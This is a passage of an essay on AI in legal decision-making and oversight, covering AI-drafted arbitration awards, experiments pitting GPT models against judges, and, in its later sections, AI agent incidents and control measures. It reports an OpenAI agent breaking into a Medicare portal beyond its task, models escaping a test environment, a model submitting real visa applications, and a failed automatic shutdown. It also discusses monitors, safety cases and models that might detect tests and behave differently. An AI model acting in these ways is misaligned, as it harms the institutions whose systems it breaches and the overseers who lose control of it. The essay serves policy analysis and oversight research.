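The human arbitrator's review matters more than a first review usually does, because the losing side has almost no further recourse. Under American federal law, a court can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased. But the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

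Quebec's courts do not correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes either, but in April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. According to Gowling WLG, the challengers also argued that the award broke Quebec law on time limits for legal claims. The court rejected this argument because an error of law is not a reason to annul an award, and added that the 90-day notice period in dispute was valid in any case.

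The court therefore annulled the award without finding that its result was wrong. The parties had a right to the arbitrator's own decision, whether or not the AI's decision was correct. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court said that an award may stand if AI played only a minor or secondary part.

This right will be hard to enforce when arbitrators use better AI. Invented citations exposed the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on AI, but a tool that cited real cases correctly would not have left that evidence. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors. A court could require arbitrators to keep notes of their own reasoning, but an AI could write those notes too.

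Companies that choose the AAA's system at least know that an AI will draft the award. They could still complain that the human arbitrator failed to exercise independent judgment, which Law360 expects to be one of the main grounds for challenges. It is doubtful that American courts would enforce an award that no human signed, even if both sides had agreed to go without a human signature.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 against federal judges

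The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have compared AI models with judges in two experiments. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came from a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

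Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier research had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success. The judges' results are less certain than the model's because only about eight judges decided each of the four versions of the case.

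The second experiment used GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. A passenger is hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the court must decide which state's law governs the claim. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* recounts that the materials varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a *rule* or a *standard*. A rule might always apply the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might apply the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute, which leaves more room for judgment. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, and 61 federal judges did so in about half.

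Posner and Saran are cautious about concluding that GPT-5 is the better judge. They count every departure from the law as an error, but point out that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. They also ask whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one, given that it decided like students whom few people would want on the bench. Their first paper argues that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*). A judge who can depart from a rule can avoid a terrible result that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

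This defence suits some departures better than others. If a judge lets the subcontractor recover his $30,000 because the contractor plainly wanted the drains and has benefited from them, she may be correcting a clause that works badly in his case. If she does so because he reminds her of her brother, the next subcontractor has good reason to complain. The experiments do not show which motive a judge had. Some judges in the choice-of-law experiment simply got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Judges who depart from the law for good reasons should be willing to say so, because an appeal court cannot examine those reasons if the judges pretend to follow the rule.

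Both experiments used cases in which the researchers could say what the law required. They give good evidence that a 2025 model could apply settled law more reliably than many federal judges, but much less evidence about cases that existing law does not settle.

### What an appeal is for when the first decision is better

Courts have long heard appeals from decision-makers who know more than they do, although people usually think of an appeal as a second look by someone more expert. A trial judge who has watched the witnesses is better placed to decide who is lying, so American appeal courts overturn a judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, but decide questions of law afresh. The highest court's final say doesn't depend on its making the fewest mistakes either. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the US Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final".

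Appeals serve at least four purposes, and greater accuracy in the first decision affects each of them differently.

*Correcting errors* suffers most. When 100 of 1,000 appeals were justified, the reviewer in the break-even example corrected 50 wrong decisions and overturned 45 correct ones. Suppose that, if she could overturn only "clearly wrong" decisions instead of deciding each case afresh, she would catch 20% of errors instead of 50% and overturn 0.5% of correct decisions instead of 5%.

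| Justified appeals per 1,000 | Fresh decision: corrected / spoiled | Only clear mistakes: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 / 45 | 20 / 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 / 49 | 4 / 4.9 |

Deference makes the appeal more useful in the first row. In the second row, where the AI has improved and justified appeals are rarer, even a deferential reviewer does slightly more harm than good. She could still help by focusing on new evidence and on premises she can check, such as whether the text message about the drains exists.

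*Settling disputed values* does not depend on accuracy in the same way. In the subcontractor's case, the contractor wants the certainty of a written rule and the subcontractor wants fair payment for work that the manager requested. Somebody must decide how much each consideration counts. An AI will also take a position on such questions, but different models may take different positions. Vanderbilt Law School described an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract for a better offer when compensation could make up the other side's loss. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases.

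The models differed over whether a promise is more than a duty to pay compensation, not over any fact. Legal scholars have debated that question for over a century, and an organisation that chose either model to decide contract cases would take a side, probably without knowing it. An appeal to people with a mandate to settle such questions would be worthwhile even if they were worse than the AI at everything else. Human judges also disagree about values, and the outcome of a case may depend on which judge hears it. But a single model would apply the same view in every case, so a questionable view would do more damage, though it would also be easier to find and correct.

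*Developing the law* mainly serves future cases. When an appeal court decides for the first time whether a text message counts as written approval, thousands of companies can adjust their contracts. It makes little sense to ask whether the court is more accurate than the trial judge when the rule does not exist yet. But the court needs to understand the rule's consequences, and AI could help with that.

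A few well-chosen appeals serve this purpose, so it does not justify reviewing every decision. Arbitration contributes little to it because awards are often confidential. Gorer worries that an AI trained on past awards could reinforce old patterns without anyone evaluating them critically. If arbitrators have always strictly required written approval, the AI probably will too, even after the industry has moved to agreeing everything by phone.

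Courts also exercise public authority, since their rulings let officials seize property or lock people up. In a close case, there may be no better answer for a more accurate judge to find. Posner said in his lecture that he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can criticise a human judge's choice and hold her to it in the next case. An official who must answer for the ruling could provide that benefit even if she accepted the AI's view of the facts.

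### Arguments for a human decision that do not rest on accuracy

If the right to a human decision rests on people being more accurate than AI, it will disappear in each field as AI overtakes them. Several writers have therefore looked for a justification that would hold even if AI made no mistakes. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI would be legitimate even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery treats transparency, accuracy and accountability as "easy" problems by comparison, because people can at least imagine solutions to them.

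One proposed justification for the right to a human decision is *role reversibility*, the idea that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued for it in a 2019 article. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that other citizens could one day judge her, which makes the verdict a form of self-government. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggested that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because an AI that cannot go to prison or lose its home decides without sharing the defendant's risk.

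A critic can reply that the reversal of roles is often imaginary. A federal judge with a secure salary will almost certainly never be a tenant three months behind on the rent. An innocent defendant might prefer acquittal by a machine to conviction by twelve citizens who could, in theory, have been in his place. The argument for human judges does not claim that they make fewer mistakes, so its defenders must say how many extra wrongful convictions they would accept to uphold the principle.

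Role reversibility may work better as a demand on the people who adopt the AI. Legislators who replace judges with software accept the same risk as everyone else if the software will also hear their own cases, but not if wealthy litigants can still pay for a human. Gorer fears arbitration could develop this way, with human arbitrators for high-value disputes and AI for the rest.

The argument from dignity is that a person who may lose something important deserves a hearing from someone who understands what the loss means. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a related objection to AI judges. On this view, even if an AI could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, its prediction would be based on correlations between such things as syntax patterns in legal texts, rather than on the litigant's reasons.

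Supporters of AI arbitration answer that human judges often fail to make people feel heard. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court who led the American Arbitration Association when it launched the tool, argues in the association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that repeating the parties' claims back to them can make the process fairer and the outcome easier to accept. A subcontractor who has corrected the AI's summary line by line has better evidence that it registered his argument than he would get from a silent judge. However, a summary gives him neither an acknowledgement that he has been wronged nor a meaningful apology. He probably does not need these in a dispute over a $30,000 invoice, but a parent who may lose custody of a child has a much stronger claim to them.

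The third argument concerns democratic authority. Judges get their power from a constitution, and elected officials usually have some part in appointing or removing them. No voter chose the AI or the company that trained it. The best answer is that a legislature can authorise software by statute, as it already authorises speed cameras. In arbitration the answer is simpler, because the arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, and the parties can agree to use an AI.

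Authorising a judicial AI is harder than authorising a speed camera, because a routine update from the AI's maker can change how it weighs competing values after the legislature has approved it. The legislature could require public tests and formal approval for each new version, which would give elected officials control over the system without putting a human in every case.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

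In a 2020 article, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to give individual and reasoned decisions, and harm to others. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, poorly reasoned and hard to explain. He proposed that people should usually have a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead, which they could enforce in court.

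In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a benefits agency's model gives 1,000 disability claimants an 83% chance of returning to work within a year, about 830 of them should do so. Huq's right is broader, because he also uses it to address privacy, discrimination and due process. It is attractive because a court could order tests across thousands of cases and require the agency to repair the model, while a caseworker who forecasts less well than the model can do neither.

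But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 60% of all claimants return to work, a model that gives everyone a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Courts would also have to require the model to distinguish people who will recover from people who won't. Even a model that passes both tests can be wrong about the woman with the damaged spine, who cares about her own claim, not the average. Huq could reply that human review gives her no better guarantee, and that she should be able to correct her data and have the model rerun.

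A more serious limit on Huq's proposal is that some decisions can't be checked against outcomes. A court can find out how many claimants went back to work, but no later event will show whether the subcontractor deserved his money. Huq himself ties the proper limits of machine decisions to the technical limits of predictive tools. The right he proposes therefore suits forecasts much better than disputes about what a contract or a statute should mean.

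### Volokh's test of persuasion

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for those disputes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). A panel of experienced lawyers would read opinions by an AI and by human judges on the same cases, without knowing who wrote which. If they found the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as those of an ordinary competent judge, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He chose persuasion over correctness because lawyers have no independent way to check the answers to hard cases, and already assess judges by the quality of their opinions. He would not require the AI to understand or sincerely believe what it wrote.

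Volokh suggested trying AI judges in arbitration first, and the AAA has now partly done so. His test would check the AAA's system better than the signature of an arbitrator who has already read the system's draft.

But an AI that writes better than its readers could persuade them of a wrong result. Posner also says in his lecture that an AI can produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for its decision. The loan model that treated the same debt ratio as decisive for one applicant and unimportant for another would have done well on Volokh's test if the panel had read only one of the two decisions.

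Volokh anticipated the worry about persuasion, and he can fairly reply that human judges also write persuasive opinions for bad rulings. The panel could protect itself by asking the AI to write another opinion that reaches the opposite result. If the lawyers find both equally convincing, they can't use the writing to judge who should win. They would learn more by giving the AI many pairs of similar cases and checking whether it treats the cases in each pair alike, although they would still have to decide which differences should matter.

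## An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal: notice and appeal without a clear decision

An arbitration award has a text, a date and two named parties, so the losing side knows what to challenge. An AI *agent*, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching websites, running programs and sending emails, may leave no such record. In June 2026 an agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September.

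The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then breached the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

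Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it had wanted to give a complete account and should have shared its early findings sooner.

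*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case at Anthropic, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

### Which of 200 steps is the decision?

Notice, explanation, review and appeal all depend on a decision, a known person whom it affects, and time for that person to respond. The Medicare breach had none of these. The agent took a series of actions for a research task, none of which was a decision about anybody. If it had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to work out whose they were before it could tell those patients, and by then it would have been too late for them to object.

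Everyday tasks raise the same problems. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to fill a vacant flat, and a nurse applies. The agent takes 200 steps to handle her application. Most are trivial, such as opening a payslip, but six matter.

| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Searches for the nurse's name and finds an eviction case about another woman with the same name | Yes |
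| 58 | Writes "possible past eviction" in the nurse's file | Yes |
| 59 | Copies the note to a database that other letting agencies use | Only if every agency that read it corrects its files |
| 130 | Moves the nurse from first to fourth on the list | Yes |
| 171 | Signs a lease with someone else | Not easily, because the new tenant now has rights |
| 200 | Sends the nurse a refusal | Yes, but the flat has gone |

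Step 200 is the only step that produces a letter to her, so it is the obvious point for notice, but the letter comes after the lease. Step 130 probably lost her the flat, although it looks like sorting a list. The mistake came at step 58. Step 59 could do the most damage, because the note may lose her the next ten flats as well, yet it isn't a decision in any ordinary sense.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision, helps a little. A court could treat the eviction note the same way if such notes nearly always lead to refusals. But someone would first have to find step 58, and the nurse has no reason to suspect it exists.

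If she were sent a notice at every step, she would get 200 messages and ignore them. Having a person approve every step would be worse. If the agent gets one step in a thousand wrong and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of applications will contain at least one mistake. Over ten applications, the reviewer in the break-even example would check 2,000 steps, repair one mistake and block about 100 correct steps. At a minute per step, the checking would take more than 33 hours.

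It makes more sense to treat the whole run as one decision and require notice before the first step that is hard to undo. The letting agency would have to ask the nurse about the eviction before step 59. She knows she has never been evicted, so she can correct the mistake as easily as an Uber driver can explain a detour. This rule doesn't protect the other woman, who has not applied for anything and whose court case the agent is now circulating. It also fails if the agent does something nobody at the letting agency expected, as OpenAI's agent did.

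### Limits, records and reversible actions

One protection that doesn't require anyone to judge each step is to limit the agent's authority in advance. The letting agency could allow it to read documents and draft letters but give it no means of signing leases or writing to shared databases. The manager who sets these limits only has to know that a signed lease is hard to undo, even if the agent is better than she is at choosing tenants. The limits should be part of the agent's access rather than its instructions, because Anthropic's model was told to use a practice form and was still able to reach the real one.

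OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets different limits for different stages of a model's life. According to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour, on software that blocks dangerous requests, and on monitoring. The strictest limits therefore end at about the point where the model becomes useful. The letting agency faces the same trade-off, since an agent that can't sign leases saves it less work.

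Limits also make it easier to identify what went wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US federal agencies, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An investigator can often show that an agent entered a system without permission even if she could not have done its research herself. She may have more trouble with unwritten limits, which the definition also covers. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the letting agent should have searched for the nurse's name.

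To find out what an agent did, investigators need records that the agent cannot change. The operator can store them on a separate system and link each entry mathematically to the one before, so that investigators can detect later changes. These records are good evidence of what the agent did but not of why, because models often leave factors that influenced their actions out of their written reasoning. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep.

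The GovAI brief also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an unclear case, in which a group called Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed it. People harmed by an agent have no one to complain to if its operator can't be identified.

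Reversible actions give people time to respond. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications, so the model's mistake had little effect. A letting agency could similarly give the nurse time to reply by reserving the flat for a day, at some cost to the landlord. But nobody can undo the copying of a medical record, so the options are to prevent such harms or compensate people for them.

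### Reporting deadlines

About twelve weeks passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. The company took up to 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to report it. A three-day deadline that started on 12 August would have removed most of the second delay, but Australia would still have heard about eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the first delay, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. Governments also need someone ready to receive the reports, since Services Australia checked the inbox once a day.

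Much depends on which incidents companies must report. In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

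The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. These could lead companies to report sooner, but might also shield careless ones. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately.

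### The 35-second halt

A person who cannot follow everything an agent does may still be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if Control Room itself fails. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function.

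On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

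Control Room should shorten the two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and in the Medicare case nobody knew for weeks that there was anything to stop. If the letting agent takes five seconds per step, it completes all 200 steps in under 17 minutes. If people responded as slowly as they did in September, it could refuse the nurse before anyone acknowledged an alert. If someone intervened earlier, it could still take another seven steps in the 35 seconds before it stopped.

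Recognising when to halt the agent is therefore the harder part. It still takes less skill than correcting the agent's work, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm. A radiologist who overrules a correct reading may harm a patient, whereas a researcher who pauses a harmless training run loses some computing time and can restart it. The researcher can therefore act on weak suspicions even if most turn out to be wrong.

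Pausing an agent is riskier once it is doing real work. If someone stops the letting agent after it has rejected three applicants but before it has signed with the fourth, all four are left waiting. Stopping an agent that orders drugs for a hospital could endanger patients. Operators would need to plan safe stopping points and have people ready to take over. They would also need AI help to notice problems, since no team can read billions of runs.

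Only OpenAI can use Control Room. Services Australia could have taken its own portal offline if it had known about the breach, but it had no way to stop the agent. Legislators could require companies to staff a contact point with the power to pause an agent when an outsider reports a problem. This would be the closest equivalent to an appeal, because someone would have to act on a complaint, and the complainant would not have to identify the step that went wrong.

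### Safety cases need competent readers

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

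A safety case for training an agent might rest on three claims: the agent cannot reach the internet; if it does, monitors will notice within 15 minutes; and its run will then stop automatically. The events of 20 September contradicted the first and third. An engineer could have challenged the third claim beforehand, without understanding the model, by asking to see the shutdown work on a live run.

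Other claims are harder to check. The developer may argue that because the model behaved well in thousands of tests, it will behave well in use. To assess this, a reader has to judge whether the model might detect a test and act differently, and whether the tests covered the dangerous situations. A more capable model may find a strategy that she would not think of. The competence gap remains, but she is better placed than someone supervising each step because she has weeks instead of seconds, can ask for more experiments, and can withhold approval until she gets them.

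日本時事新聞 reports that at OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release. The first two groups are part of OpenAI's organisation, so they are less independent of it than an aviation regulator is of an airline. Even a sound safety case for a model would do little to protect the nurse unless the letting agency also had to show that its own use of the model was safe, for example that the agent never relies on a court record without confirming whose it is.

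### Australia's planned laws

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. It plans an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government has not published the full review. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

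Some headlines, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), went further than the recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the relevant recommendation, which says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

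The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would suit agents well, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions instead of looking for a person who chose the harmful step. Courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and could consider whether the company had limited the agent's access, kept records and tested its means of stopping the agent. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

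The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" If the new regulator cannot hire them, it will receive safety reports it cannot evaluate.

The plans announced so far mainly concern AI companies' duties to the government. If an agent copied a patient's records, she would still depend on the health agency, or on existing privacy law, to find out.

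## Experiments with reviewers who are helped by AI

If Australia's planned regulator cannot hire enough people who can assess advanced AI, it could give AI assistants to the people it has. A benefits agency could do the same for its caseworkers. Researchers call this approach *scalable oversight*, a term for methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, usually with AI help. Three linked studies, all involving the researcher Rishub Jain, have tested it with ordinary people.

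In these studies, researchers looked for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors suggests that this is rare when the AI is the better judge, so the researchers tried to find the questions on which people still do better.

### Opportunity, risk and the ideal router

The largest of the three studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), also has the clearest measures. People and AI models answered the same 3,957 questions, each with a known answer. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out an order or refuse it as unsafe, and others asked whether an AI's report to its manager was deceptive. The 416 raters worked separately, and the researchers used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

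The table compares these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The *opportunity* is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, here 12.7%. The *risk* is the 15.5% of questions on which using the human answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. A *router* is a rule that decides, question by question, whose answer to use. An ideal router picks the correct answer whenever the person or the AI has it, so its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Nobody can build an ideal router, because it would have to know the answers already, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any real router.

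An ideal router picks the correct answer whenever either the AI or the reviewer has it. Its gain over the more accurate of the two equals the share of cases that only the reviewer gets right (the opportunity) or the share that only the AI gets right (the risk), whichever is smaller. Two judges who fail on exactly the same questions therefore gain nothing from working together. The opportunity also cannot exceed the AI's error rate. If a benefits system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, even perfect routing to a perfect caseworker raises accuracy by only two percentage points.

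People answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 34.7% incorrectly. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of the questions (62.5% of 34.7%). The actual share was nine points lower because people tend to get the same questions wrong as the AI.

These figures also fit the break-even formula. People correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong (*c*) and incorrectly answered about 24% of the questions it got right (*w*). If human answers always replaced Sonnet's, the break-even error rate would be about 39%. Sonnet's error rate is lower, at 34.7%, so replacing all its answers would reduce accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

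### Sending people the answers the AI is least sure of

A real router needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, and the usual choice is the AI's own confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI checker searched the web for evidence on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common rating counted as its answer, and the share of ratings that matched it counted as its confidence.

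The checker alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. That is about 30 more correct answers, enough to raise accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

This worked because the checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people had less trouble than the checker with the sentences that were hard for it. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

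The method did much less well on a wider range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,886 items, including graduate-level science, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The routing tests excluded one set because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 98% of it right. On the remaining test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best router 69.3%. The router's gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone is about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance.

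People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the routers found few of those. On the deception questions, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues had more room to gain from combining people and AI, but got a similar result. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. For each one, they reported whichever router did best on the test questions. Even with this generous scoring, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some routers helped slightly. The best way of combining Sonnet with unaided people gained about one point out of a possible twelve over the whole test set. One router for Gemini 3 Flash, the study's other main model, always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 test questions on which people could have corrected the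 AI.

If a benefits agency used confidence-based routing, its caseworkers would see only the claims on which its software reported low confidence. If the software wrongly refused a claim with high confidence, no caseworker would see it unless the claimant appealed. The agency would therefore need to accept appeals at any confidence level.

### Candidate lists and split tasks

The researchers also tried to improve the human answers, mainly with two kinds of help. A *candidate list* shows the person a few possible answers, each with a short reason, and lets her choose. *Task splitting* breaks a question into smaller ones. The AI answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person.

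For the woman with the damaged spine, a candidate list might give the caseworker the options "refuse, because she worked in March", "approve, because her injury meets the rules" and "ask for a new medical report". Task splitting might divide the case into separate questions about whose wages the payroll record shows, which rule applies and what the latest scan found.

Task splitting worked best when a question was a chain of smaller ones. Xu and colleagues tested it on 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure. On the 20 that required people to look up several facts and combine them, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% with task splitting, compared with 30% for the AI alone. The samples are small, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

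Splitting cases into smaller questions gave the wrong answer in all 17 deception cases. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI assistant in a benefits office could make the same mistake if it split a claim into questions about hours, dates and income limits but never asked whether the wages belonged to someone else.

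Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the AI state the overall aim and explain how each part served it. But the AI often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly looked over its answers.

Splitting a question into smaller ones could also hide a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini worked out the right name by itself, but the raters saw only the smaller questions and some of its partial answers. The three raters each started from a different partial answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

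### Fewer corrections with help

Shi and colleagues' most important result appears only when the questions are divided by whether the AI answered them correctly. They compared candidate lists with Sonnet's answers because Sonnet wrote the lists, and task splitting with Gemini's answers because Gemini split the tasks.

| Raters | Compared with | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
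|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate list | Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| Unaided | Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| Task splitting | Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, raters were right much less often on the questions the AI got wrong. Task splitting still raised their overall accuracy by two points, because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Raters with split tasks were also about a point more accurate than Gemini alone. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that task splitting had made the raters better reviewers.

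One case involved an AI trader that bought shares after repeated insider tips and then told its manager that it had considered the tips. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed. The candidate list gave reasons for both answers, and all three raters who saw it called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have gone along with the accusation despite their doubts.

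Showing reviewers a list of the AI's candidate answers may do little to protect people. When the AI's top answer was wrong but the correct one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers had put the candidates in random order and hidden the AI's confidence, so raters could not simply take the first one or the one the AI was most confident in.

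Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this. Seeing a list of the AI's candidate answers raised raters' accuracy on the 122 uncertain questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. The lists therefore did not make raters less accurate where the AI was wrong, but there was little room for a drop, since unaided raters were right on only 19.3% of those questions. Raters still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong.

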